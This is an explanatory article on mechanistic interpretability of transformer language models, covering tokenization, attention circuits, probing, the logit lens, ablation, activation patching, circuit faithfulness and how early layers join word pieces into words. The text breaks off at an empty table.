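# How language models turn word-level context into subword and letter predictions

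## Tokens, words and letters inside a transformer

A language model is a program that takes text and computes how probable each possible continuation is. It works in tokens, which are words, pieces of words, single characters or punctuation marks, and it treats each token as an indivisible unit. Most common English words are single tokens, but the same models can spell a word letter by letter, shorten a name to its acronym and finish a word from its opening fragment. In all of these tasks, the model has to use information about a whole word to choose a smaller unit. How it does this is a question for mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into steps a person can follow. Researchers have studied this question mainly in transformers, the network design behind nearly all large language models.

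### How a tokenizer cuts text

A separate program, the tokenizer, splits text into tokens before the model receives it. The usual method is byte-pair encoding (BPE), a compression technique that *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted to language. The algorithm starts from single characters, counts every adjacent pair in a body of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats. Frequent words end up as single symbols, while rare words stay split into subwords. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) gives the typical vocabulary size as 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, though some vocabularies are larger.

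The tokenizer splits new text by applying the same merges in a fixed order of priority, and changing that order can change the tokens. *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* (Sato and Sasano, 2026) gives an example with the string "abcd" and the space before it. If the rule that joins "b" to "c" comes before the rule that joins "c" to "d", the result is " a" + "bcd". With those two rules swapped, the result is " ab" + "cd". Frequency determines these splits, so they may not fall where a linguist would put them.

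The same word can therefore reach the model in different forms. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) gives the example of "table", which may arrive as one token or as "ta" + "ble". These differences often arise because most tokenizers attach the space before a word to the word itself. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) notes that " Ralph" with its space can be one token, while "Ralph" straight after an opening quotation mark splits into "R" + "alph".

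The tokenizer then replaces each token with its number in the vocabulary, which doesn't encode the token's letters. If "cat" is entry 5847, that number doesn't indicate a c, an a or a t, or any connection to the entry for the single letter "c". A model that reads "strawberry" as one or a few tokens receives only one or a few numbers, which Barolo says is why models until recently miscounted its r's. *CharBench* (2025), a test suite for tasks on characters, is consistent with this for one kind of question, finding that models locate a letter less accurately when the token containing it is longer.

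In *One Byte, One Token*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave a model direct access to letters and measured the effect. They cut the vocabulary of Qwen3.8-27B from 248,320 tokens to 384, so that every byte of text became its own token, and continued the training. Without step-by-step reasoning before the answer, the score on CUTE, a benchmark of character tasks, rose from 75.2 to 84.0. Some of that gain may come from the extra training data, which included dictionaries. The new model was also slower, because each step produced three to five times less text.

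Ordinary models learn some spelling indirectly. Sato and Sasano trained a small classifier to judge, from the vector a model stores for a token, whether the token contains a given letter. The classifier was right 75.5% of the time on GPT-2 and 84.0% on the larger GPT-J, where guessing would score 50%. Part of this knowledge comes from the tokenizer. When they trained a small model on text with every letter replaced at random, the classifier's score fell to chance, as expected, with whole words as tokens, but stayed at 58.2% with BPE tokens. BPE's merge rules make some token endings more likely than others before a token that begins a certain way, and a model can learn letters from those patterns.

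### One prediction, step by step

A transformer keeps one vector for each position in the token sequence. At the start, the vector at position $i$ is the embedding of the token there: a list of numbers, learned in training, that the model looks up in a table with one row per vocabulary entry. In Llama 2 7B, a model from Meta with 32 layers, the list has 4,096 numbers. Each layer then adds to it. In the compact form that Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, use, which leaves out normalisation and the encoding of position,

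$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

where $x_i^{l}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^{l}$ is the contribution of the layer's attention heads and $f_i^{l}$ that of its MLP (multilayer perceptron).

Elhage and colleagues call this running vector the residual stream. Every component only adds to it, so at any depth it is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Information stays in the vector until a later component cancels it. The vector also has enough dimensions for components to add information along different directions without interference, so it can hold a word's identity and one of its letters at once.

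Attention heads carry information from one position to another. GPT-2 Small, the smallest model of its family, has 12 layers with 12 heads in each, and the heads of a layer run in parallel. What a single head adds at position $i$ is

$$h(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the vector at an earlier position (or at $i$ itself), and $A_{ij}$ is the share of position $i$'s attention that goes to position $j$. The shares add up to one. The matrix $W_V$ maps the source vector to a much smaller one, often of 64 or 128 numbers, and $W_O$ expands the result and writes it into the residual stream at $i$. These two matrices form the head's OV circuit, which determines what the head writes.

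A different pair of matrices, the QK circuit, decides where the head looks:

$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

$W_Q$ turns the vector at the current position into a query, and $W_K$ turns the vector at each candidate position into a key. The better the two match, the higher the score. The constant $d_k$ is the number of entries in the query. The softmax function converts the scores into positive shares.

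Elhage and colleagues found attention heads in one-layer models that help complete a word split into several tokens when the same word appeared earlier as a single token. For example, if " Ralph" appeared earlier as one token and the current token is "R", the head's QK circuit matches "R" with earlier tokens that could be the complete word, so the head attends to " Ralph". Its OV circuit then raises the score of "alph" as the next token.

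Separating the two circuits limits what a head can do. Once a position attends to a source, what the head writes depends only on the source, and the destination affects only how strongly the head writes it. Elhage and colleagues give the example of a head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". This head must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because what it writes cannot depend jointly on the source and the destination.

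An MLP multiplies the vector at one position by a matrix, passes the result through a nonlinear function, multiplies that by a second matrix and adds the product to the original vector. It can therefore respond to a combination of two facts in the same vector, but it has no access to any other position.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by the unembedding matrix. This yields one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

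### Why information only travels forward, and only through attention

The sum in the head's formula runs over $j \le i$. This restriction, called the causal mask, lets each position draw only on itself and earlier positions. During training the model predicts the next token at every position at once, and without the mask each position could copy the answer from the next position. If "table" is split into "ta" and "ble", the position of "ta" has no access to "ble", so a vector for the whole word can form only at "ble" or later. In *From Tokens to Words* (2024), Kaplan and colleagues found that models rebuild words from their pieces internally, a process known as detokenization.

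The embedding table, the MLPs and the unembedding work on each position separately. Only attention heads can move information between positions (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024, *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*). Without attention heads, a model could predict the next token only from the current one. It would learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack", and little beyond such pairs.

Some recent models also use layers other than full attention to move information between positions. In Qwen3.8-27B, only 16 of the 64 layers use full attention. The other 48 are Gated DeltaNet layers, which carry a running summary forward along the sequence. GPT-2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 have no such layers.

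### What a spelling prompt demands

Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, tested spelling with prompts that list a few worked examples, such as "hello : h e l l o", and then give a new token to spell. Suppose the new token is "table" and the model has got as far as

"table : t a b"

The correct next letter is "l". The model computes its logits at the position of "b", where the residual stream began as the embedding of the letter "b". That embedding would be the same if the word were "cabin" or "ribbon". The word's identity is four positions back, at "table", in a vector that began as the embedding of a single vocabulary entry, not divided into letters. So the model has to recover a letter from the word's identity and move information from the position of "table" to the position of "b".

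In principle, this can happen in either order. Early layers might compute the letters at the position of "table", and attention heads might then carry the right one to the position of "b". Or the heads might carry the word's identity to the position of "b", where later MLPs turn it into a letter. Researchers cannot distinguish these orders from the final logits alone, so they have to look inside the network, by reading out its vectors or by swapping parts of one run into another.

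The model must also choose the correct letter out of the five in "table". Because of the causal mask, the vector at "table" cannot contain the fact that three letters have already been written; only later positions can hold it. When a head attends to "table" from the positions of "t", "a" and "b", its OV circuit writes the same vector at each position, apart from its size. A single head therefore cannot supply "a" after "t" and "l" after "b" by attending to the word alone. Either several heads with different outputs supply the letters together, or a component at the destination combines the word's identity with a record of how far the spelling has gone.

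Hiraoka and Inui tested only words that are single tokens, because splitting a word can expose its letters. If "tokens" is split into "token" + "s", the last letter is its own token, and a model can get it right without any knowledge of spelling.

### Letters, initials and pieces

Spelling asks for the next letter of a word. Two neighbouring tasks look much like it but make different demands on the network.

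To complete an acronym, a model has to predict the initial of a word. Given "The Cane Knee Lender (CK", it should continue with "L". It has to pick the right word among the three but does not have to count letters within it. García-Carrasco and colleagues chose words that GPT-2 splits after the capital, such as " C" + "ane", so the initial is its own token in the input and is easier to find than a letter in a spelling task. Their results are therefore evidence about how a model moves a letter, and much less about how it extracts one from a longer token.

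To finish a half-written word, a model has to predict its next piece, such as "alph" after "R". That piece may be one letter or many, and the correct one depends on the tokenizer as well as the word. A model can therefore fail to complete a word even when the context makes clear which word is intended. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are you going to finish that?*, gave a small Llama 3.2 model the text "natural language processin". The model assigned the obvious continuation, "g", a probability of only 0.002. Because " processing" is a single token, the model almost never saw the fragments " process" and "in" followed by "g" in training, so it treated those fragments as evidence against "g".

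### Depth in the network

Studies of these tasks often report where in the network a step happens, but layer numbers are hard to compare between models of different sizes. Layer 8 is two thirds of the way through GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, but only a quarter of the way through Llama 2 7B, which has 32. Relative depth solves this by measuring position on a scale from 0.0 at the embedding to 1.0 at the final layer. "Mid-network" means a relative depth of around 0.5.

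These steps happen at quite different depths. Busigin and Pinter report that, across twelve models, pieces are joined into words in the first 6 to 30% of layers. In Hiraoka and Inui's spelling tests, the next letter becomes much easier to read from the vectors of Llama 3 8B about 45% of the way through the layers, and later than that in Gemma-7B. In GPT-2 Small, the heads that copy initials are in layers 8 to 11 (counting from zero), the last third of the network. These figures come from different models, tasks and measurement methods, so they cannot be combined into a timetable for any single model.

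## How researchers find out which component carries what

Researchers trace information through a model by reading its vectors and weights, or by changing part of the computation and measuring the effect on the answer. Only an intervention can show that the answer depends on a component, but reading takes less work and helps researchers choose where to intervene.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one property from a model's internal vectors. To look for letters, they run the model on many words, save the vector at a chosen layer and position, and label each vector with the correct letter. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the usual form:

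$$\hat{y} = g(W_{\text{probe}}\,h_{\ell} + b_{\text{probe}})$$

Here $h_{\ell}$ is the saved vector at layer $\ell$, the probe learns $W_{\text{probe}}$ and $b_{\text{probe}}$, and $g$ turns the result into a prediction $\hat{y}$. The language model doesn't change. The classifier that Sato and Sasano trained to detect letters in token vectors was a probe. Training a separate probe at every layer shows how deep in the network a letter becomes readable.

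High accuracy means the vector contains the information in a form the probe can extract, but the probe may have learned part of the answer itself. If the same words appear in training and testing, it can memorise which word has which letter, and then the vector only has to identify the word. Testing on new words rules this out. Another safeguard is the selectivity control, which *Before the Choice* (2026) traces to work by Hewitt and Liang in 2019. Researchers give each word a random label and train the same probe on those labels. If the probe learns them equally well, its success on real letters is only weak evidence about the model.

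A model's answer may not depend on information that a probe can recover from the model. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which a model had to pick the right value from about 50 candidates. When it picked wrongly, a probe on its last layer still recovered the right value 73.9% of the time, 37 times chance. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), researchers split a true/false probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into features and removed some of them from the model. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's behaviour flipped up to 27% of answers. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. So a probe that finds "l" at some layer shows that "l" is available there, but not that any later component uses it.

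### The logit lens

The logit lens gives a provisional ranking of next tokens partway through the network. Researchers take the residual stream after a chosen layer, skip the remaining layers, and apply the model's own final normalisation and unembedding matrix, so the method needs no training. After "table : t a b", for example, the lens can show the layer at which "l" reaches the top of the ranking.

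Researchers can also apply the unembedding matrix to one component at a time. The residual stream is a sum that includes each attention head's output, so multiplying a single head's output by this matrix gives the amount that head adds directly to each token's score, apart from the effect of normalisation.

Both versions of the lens detect only information that already points towards an output token. A middle layer may hold the third letter of "table" in a direction that the unembedding matrix doesn't read, and a later MLP may convert it into one that the matrix does read. In that case, a probe could find the letter several layers before the lens does. The lens also misses a head's indirect effects, such as changing where a later head attends. *PatchLens* (2026) distinguishes the lens, which reads the internal state, from patching, which intervenes on it.

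### Attention patterns and OV weights

Researchers can also examine which tokens an attention head attends to and what it would output. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used both to study how GPT-2 Small continues prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. This task, called indirect object identification (IOI), has become the standard test case for these methods.

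Three late heads stood out, and at the last position they gave the correct name an average of 0.59 of their attention. Attention weights alone don't show what a head writes, so Wang and colleagues turned to the OV weights. They multiplied the vector at each name after the first layer by a head's OV matrix and then by the unembedding matrix, which simulates a head that gives the name all its attention. For all three heads, the same name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Wang and colleagues called the three heads name mover heads.

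The OV weights describe what a head would write if it attended to a token, but not whether it does, so they can mislead on their own. In a small character-level transformer trained on Nietzsche's writings, one head looked like it matched brackets because its OV weights raised the score of ")" when it attended to "(". On a handful of test sentences, though, the head attended to the most recent opening bracket, even if that bracket was already closed. In "A (B (C) D", it gave more attention to the bracket before "C", which was closed, than to the one before "B", which was still open.

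### Zero and mean ablation

Ablation removes a component's contribution and lets the rest of the model run as usual. If the right answer is no longer the top prediction, the prediction depended on something in that contribution.

The simplest way to test a component is to set its output to zero, called zero ablation, but zero isn't a neutral value. Later components may depend on a head's average output as a fixed offset, so removing it can make them fail even if the head carried no useful information about the prompt. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results and suspected this was why.

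Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a set of reference prompts. This removes information that varies across those prompts and keeps what they share. For example, an attention head's average output over many acronym prompts no longer indicates a particular letter, but it may still indicate that a capital letter comes next.

Researchers therefore have to choose the reference prompts as carefully as the component. For IOI, Wang and colleagues took their averages from sentences with three different names. Averages from ordinary IOI sentences would have kept the information that one name repeats, which the model uses to find the answer.

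### Activation patching

An ablation may break the answer without revealing which piece of information the model lost. Activation patching is more selective, because it swaps in the component's output from a different prompt. It takes three runs, shown here with two prompts from García-Carrasco and colleagues:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Cane Knee Lender (CK", where the next letter is "L". The researcher saves the output of every component.
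2. In the corrupted run, it reads "The Cane Knee Tandem (CK", where the next letter is "T".
3. In the patched run, it reads the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one component's output with the saved clean version.

If the model now gives more probability to "L", that component's output carried information that distinguishes "Lender" from "Tandem". Repeating the third run for every head, or for every layer and position, maps where that information is.

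The usual measure is the logit difference, the score of the correct token minus the score of a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{LD} = \mathrm{logit}(\text{L}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{T})$$

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, rescale it into a restoration score:

$$\text{restoration} = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

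Suppose the logit difference is 2.0 in the clean run, −1.0 in the corrupted run and 1.4 after patching one head. The patch has raised it by 2.4 out of a possible 3.0:

$$\frac{1.4 - (-1.0)}{2.0 - (-1.0)} = \frac{2.4}{3.0} = 0.8$$

A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean preference. Scores for separate components need not add up to 1, so the head's score of 0.8 doesn't mean that it accounts for 80% of the preference. In *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026) patched pairs of heads in GPT-2 Small on a test of gender bias. The effect of patching both heads was sometimes larger and sometimes smaller than the sum of their separate effects.

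The logit difference between "L" and "T" is a better measure of a head's effect than the probability of "L". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that components add to logits, while probabilities respond to logits very unevenly. A head that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on what the other components contribute. Accuracy is cruder still, since it changes only if the head changes which answer ranks first. The logit difference also cancels anything that raises "L" and "T" equally, such as a general preference for capital letters.

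The difference between the logits for "L" and "T" can still be misleading. The corrupted model favours "T", so a patch that merely damages the model may lower the logit for "T", which looks like a partial recovery of "L". Checking the two logits separately shows whether the patch raised "L" or only lowered "T".

### Needed, or enough?

The patched run above is an example of denoising, which puts clean activations into a corrupted run to test whether a component's output is enough to restore the right answer. Noising puts corrupted activations into a clean run to test whether the right answer depends on that component's clean output. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two methods are not symmetric and use two simple circuits to explain why.

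Suppose a model needs two pieces of information together. To continue "table : t a b", for example, it needs both the word's identity and a record of how far the spelling has gone. If the corrupted prompt changes both, restoring only one doesn't bring back the correct answer, so denoising misses the two components that supply them. Noising finds both components, because corrupting either one makes the answer wrong.

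Suppose two heads carry the same letter, and the model needs only one of them to predict it. Noising either one alone has no effect because the other still supplies the letter, so a researcher could wrongly conclude that neither matters. Denoising finds both, because restoring either one restores the prediction.

Denoising results are also harder to interpret late in the network, because a late component's clean output already contains the results of everything it read from earlier layers. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the two words together. Restoring only the neuron's output brings "Prize" back, even though the neuron needs the head to produce that output. A late layer can therefore have a high restoration score even if most of the computation happened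 earlier.

### What the corrupted prompt isolates

Patching traces only the information that differs between the two prompts. A model could predict the third letter of an acronym using the third word, the first two words or the letters already written, so García-Carrasco and colleagues changed each of these in turn.

| What changes | Corrupted version of "The Cane Knee Lender (CK" | What patching then traces |
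|---|---|---|
| The current word | The Cane Knee Tandem (CK | The identity of the letter to write |
| The earlier words | The Ego Icy Lender (CK | Information from words the acronym has already covered |
| The letters already written | The Cane Knee Lender (BJ | Information from the acronym so far |

A head that matters in the first experiment may show no effect in the third, without either result being wrong. All of these prompts also contain an opening bracket and require a capital letter. A component that handles only those two features produces the same output in both runs, so swapping that output changes nothing, even if the model depends heavily on it.

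The replacement should also be an ordinary prompt with the same number of tokens, so that every position has a counterpart. Some earlier studies instead added random noise to the embeddings of a prompt's key words. Zhang and Nanda compared the two approaches on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, with prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". Noise produced a sharp peak around layer 16, where the model had seemed to retrieve facts. The peak nearly vanished when they swapped in another landmark. Across their settings, it was two to five times higher with noise than with swapped words. They suspect that noise pushes the model into states that real text never produces, and they recommend swapping words.

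### Path patching

When a researcher patches a head, every later component that reads the head's output receives the change. A large effect may mean that the head writes the letter itself, or that it tells a later head where to look. Path patching separates these cases by letting the change reach only one chosen receiver. Wang and colleagues introduced the method, which works as follows for a sending head and a receiver:

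1. Run the original prompt and an altered one, and save the outputs of all heads.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output from the altered prompt. Hold every other head at its original output and let the MLPs recompute.
3. Record what the receiver would take in or compute under these conditions.
4. Run the original prompt once more, insert the recorded value at the receiver only, and let everything after it respond. The change in logit difference measures the route from sender to receiver.

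Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the end of the network. They first used the final residual stream as the receiver and found the name mover heads. They then used the queries of those heads as the receiver and found four earlier heads. These four strongly affect the answer, but indirectly, by steering the name mover heads' attention away from the repeated name.

Ordinary patching would have revealed less. When Zhang and Nanda patched heads in the IOI circuit one at a time and measured the logit difference, they found only one of the three name movers. But path patching tests pairs of components, so the number of possible experiments grows quickly. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with the whole residual stream, then moving to single components and finally to paths. Attribution graphs trace similar paths between features.

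### Testing a proposed circuit

Patching produces a list of important components, and the next step is to find out whether they can do the job without the others. Researchers keep the proposed circuit, ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the model's performance survives. They call the result faithfulness. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define it as

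$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference, $C$ the circuit, $M$ the full model and $\varnothing$ the model with every component ablated. A circuit that matches the full model scores 1. The IOI circuit has 26 heads. Wang and colleagues used a simpler ratio to test it and found that it kept 87% of the model's logit difference of 3.56.

That figure depends heavily on how the researchers ablated the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit in several reasonable ways. They ablated whole heads or single connections between components, at every token position or only some, using average activations or activations from another prompt. The scores ranged from below 0% to above 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging also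 gave a much higher figure than averaging first and then calculating the percentage.

A score above 100% isn't a success, because it means the circuit gives the right answer a larger lead over the wrong one than the full model does. This can happen when the circuit leaves out heads that reduce that lead, and GPT-2 Small has at least two such heads for IOI. Miller and colleagues also found that scores can vary widely between prompts even when the average is good, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent.

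Part of the disagreement is about what the circuit is supposed to explain. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer that researchers compiled from a known program, so the correct circuit was known. One of its connections carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. The connection seems essential under zero ablation, which destroys that information, but irrelevant when activations are swapped in from another input, which leaves the information intact. Earlier work had faulted three automatic search methods for missing this connection. Once Miller and colleagues used the same type of ablation to search for the circuit and to define the correct one, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

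The type of ablation also affects what a test of a letter circuit measures. With zero ablation, the circuit has to predict both that a capital letter comes next and which one. Mean ablation over acronym prompts preserves the information that a capital letter comes next, so the circuit only has to predict which one. García-Carrasco and colleagues used mean ablation to test their acronym circuit, so their score measures the choice of letter.

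MIB makes methods easier to compare by fixing the prompts, their corrupted versions and the metric. It tests circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of a model's connections upwards, and scores each method by how far its circuits' faithfulness is from 1 across those sizes, so 0 is the best score. For IOI in GPT-2 Small, random circuits scored 0.75. A fast approximation to patching scored 0.03 when it searched for circuits using activations from corrupted prompts, but 0.29 when it used average activations. Mueller and colleagues expected such a gap because the final test also uses corrupted prompts, so a method can score well partly by using a search that resembles the test.

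*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best new methods in a competition on the benchmark scored 0.02 on that task. Exact patching, which is much slower than the approximation, had already reached 0.02 in MIB's original tests. MIB's other main measure rewards circuits for high performance, and the winning score on it was 2.43. A circuit that matched the model at every size would score about 1, so circuits that exaggerate the model's preference can score higher than ones that match it. None of MIB's tasks involves spelling or joining word pieces, so its rankings may not apply to them.

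A faithful circuit may also be one of many. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues ran an automatic search 75 times on a simple copying task in five Pythia models, varying how common the tokens were. The searches returned different sets of connections, yet the circuits worked on one another's inputs. In all but the smallest model, a shared core kept at least 99% of their performance. The usual way of testing circuits hid this because it kept every outgoing connection of a chosen component, instead of only the connections the search selected, which inflated accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. The software toolkit *CircuitKIT* (2026) also checks whether a search finds the same circuit on fresh samples of data, partly to catch unstable results.

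### When other heads compensate

Faithfulness shows that a circuit is enough to do the task, but the model may contain a second circuit that does the same job. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) therefore adds the reverse test, in which researchers ablate the circuit and keep the rest of the model. If the circuit is complete, performance should fall as far as it does when they ablate the whole model.

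When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name mover heads at once, they expected the model to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads that had contributed little before now copied the name. Wang and colleagues called eight of these heads backup name movers and added them to the circuit. They suspect the cause is dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so favors networks that can work without those parts. The circuit was still incomplete with the backups included. Using a targeted search, they found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently, with a gap of up to 87% of the original logit difference.

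Later components can compensate for an ablated head, so a small effect from ablating a single head is not reliable evidence that the head does nothing. The compensation is usually partial, however. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which later components restored about 70% of what the ablation removed, so the effect would still be visible if the head's original contribution was large.

In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) measured how badly the reactions of later components can distort a ranking. They scored groups of heads by how much of the logit difference the model lost when they patched in corrupted activations. The backup heads scored 0.74 and the name movers only 0.14, which ranked the backups above the heads they stand in for. They then repeated the test while holding various later components at their clean values so that they could not react. The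 name movers' score rose to 1.16 and the backups' score fell to 0.60.

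## How early layers join word pieces into a word

When a tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un" + "h" + "appiness", the model starts with three vectors, none of which represents the word. It has to build a representation of the whole word from them, a process called detokenization. Researchers broadly agree that this happens in the early layers, at the position of the word's last piece. Attention heads bring information about the earlier pieces to that position, and MLPs combine it with the piece already there. Researchers disagree about how the MLPs do this, and most of the detailed evidence comes from words that the tokenizer would normally keep whole.

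### A vector for the whole word

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan and colleagues first tested whether a model's vectors distinguish words from nonwords. They took 10,000 English words that the Llama 2 tokenizer splits, and made nonwords by shuffling the pieces while keeping each one in a typical place, so that "ing" stayed at the end. They ran both groups through Llama 2 7B and classified the vector at the last piece of each word or nonword by its four nearest neighbours among labelled examples. Accuracy was close to chance in the first few layers, climbed between layers 2 and 6, and peaked at 89% in layer 13. It reached only 61% at the second-to-last piece, where the classifier should also have done well if it had merely detected pieces that often occur together.

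They then tested whether the vector identifies the word. They split single-token words, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts", and compared the vector at the last piece with every entry in the model's embedding table. This is the logit lens with the input embeddings in place of the unembedding matrix, because they wanted to read the current word, not the next one. Accuracy peaked in layer 15, where the closest entry was the original word more than 80% of the time. When typos broke the words into unusual pieces, the peak was about 40%.

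A word that the tokenizer always splits has no entry in the table. For these words, Kaplan and colleagues used Patchscopes, a technique that inserts a vector into a new prompt so that the model expresses its content as text. They prompted the model to repeat a word twice, with the saved vector in place of the word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, Llama 2 7B produced the right word 64% of the time. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's vector worked. The model may have no single vector for those words, or may have one that doesn't work as an input. In a related test, the model decoded about 73% of the split words from English Wikipedia but only 16% of those from Arabic Wikipedia.

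### Token erasure

In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) found evidence that a word-level vector loses information about the word's pieces rather than simply storing them side by side. They trained linear probes on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B to predict, from the vector at one position, the token at that position, the three before it and the one after. At the last piece of a multi-token word, the probes' accuracy on the current and previous tokens dropped sharply in the early layers. This drop, which they call token erasure, also occurred at the end of names such as "Star Wars", but not at other tokens.

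The name is stronger than the evidence supports, because a linear probe can fail to read information that is still present in another form. In the Patchscopes test, the model regenerated all of a word's pieces from one vector, so that information can't have been lost. The model may instead replace a record of the pieces with a code for the word, from which it can still produce them.

Feucht and colleagues also used the effect to search for sequences that a model treats as units. For a sequence of $n$ tokens from position $p$ to position $q$, they define an erasure score:

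$$\psi = \frac{\delta(q,0) + \sum_{t=p}^{q}\big[s(t,-1)\,\delta(t,-1) + s(t,-2)\,\delta(t,-2)\big]}{2n+1}$$

Here $\delta(t,i)$ measures forgetting as the drop, from layer 1 to layer 9, in the probability that the probe at position $t$ gives to the true token $i$ places away. The sign $s(t,i)$ is $+1$ if that token belongs to the sequence and $-1$ if it comes before the sequence. A sequence therefore scores highly if its tokens become unreadable while the tokens before it stay readable.

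Erasure is clear on average, but this score is a poor way to list the words a model can join. In 500 Wikipedia articles, the method found about 1,800 sequences for Llama 2 7B, and 44.9% were multi-token words or names. But it found fewer than 2% of the multi-token words in the text. For Llama 3 8B, only 5% of the sequences were words or names. Many of the others were longer phrases, such as "gold medalists", perhaps because Llama 3's vocabulary is four times larger, so fewer words are split.

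### How a position finds the rest of its word

To combine the pieces of a word, the model has to attend from the last piece to the earlier ones. Kaplan and colleagues measured this attention in Llama 2 7B on 5,571 two-token words. In layers 1 and 2, the second token attended significantly more to the first than single-token words attended to the token before them. In most later layers, it attended less than single-token words did.

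Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, found part of the cause in the weights of GPT-2 Small, without running any text. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token's embedding, so the first layer's attention score expands into separate terms for tokens, positions and mixtures of the two. The term that compares two tokens is

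$$T_{ij} = \frac{e_i\,W_{QK}\,e_j^{\top}}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j}$$

where $e_i$ and $e_j$ are the embeddings of the current and earlier tokens, $W_{QK}$ is the head's QK circuit as one matrix, and $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j$ come from normalisation.

Kamoda and colleagues computed this term for every pair of tokens in the vocabulary. When the current token is "iens", the two highest-scoring earlier tokens in head 0.7 are " sap" and "Al", which complete " sapiens" and "Aliens". The head also matches parts of names, such as " Jackson" with " Peter". They then tested how well each head's scores identify the tokens that come before a given token in web text. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, head 0.7 averaged 0.88. Head 0.1, which mainly matches a token with itself, averaged 0.40. The position terms are higher for nearby tokens, so the layer as a whole gives more attention to tokens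 that are both close and likely to belong together.

This analysis covers only the QK circuit, so it explains which tokens a head attends to but not what the head outputs. It also doesn't explain how the model avoids joining a complete word to the token before it. Kamoda and colleagues say that some kind of switch must turn the mechanism off for single-token words, and they leave finding it to future work.

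### What the MLPs add

Kaplan and colleagues tested the MLPs by ablation. They split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing", then looked for MLP outputs at "ing" that already matched the embedding of "eating". These occurred in about 5% of layers. When they set those outputs to zero, the share of words they could read from the last position fell from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of randomly chosen MLP outputs had almost no effect.

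This test is partly circular. The residual stream is a sum, so removing the vectors that point towards "eating" necessarily makes "eating" harder to read from it. A second experiment avoids this problem by measuring the model's answers. Kaplan and colleagues split country names in two and asked Llama 2 7B for the capitals. It was right 88% of the time. Removing random MLP outputs reduced this to 74%, and removing the ones that matched the country's name reduced it to 41%. They concluded that the model looks words up in a lexicon stored in its MLPs.

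### One word, split in different places

Busigin and Pinter designed their experiments to separate the work of attention from that of the MLPs. They used 8,933 words that the Llama 2 tokenizer keeps whole, and ran each one both as a single token and in two pieces of their own choosing. The whole-word run gives the split run a target. Their measure, canonicity, is the cosine similarity of the two runs' vectors at the word's last position, after the second-to-last layer:

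$$\text{canonicity} = \cos\!\left(h^{30}_{\text{split}},\; h^{30}_{\text{whole}}\right)$$

A value near 1 means that the model has ended up with almost the same vector either way.

The model's predictions depend heavily on where the word is split. After "ad" + "vanced", they are almost the same as after the whole word "advanced". After "advance" + "d", the model predicts "raft" and "iet", as though the "d" had begun "draft" or "diet". The model's top prediction matched the one from the whole-word run 78% of the time in the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, and 24% of the time in the lowest fifth.

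Busigin and Pinter then paired successful splits with failed ones that share a piece:

| Shared piece | Successful split | Failed split | What the two runs have in common |
|---|---|---|---|
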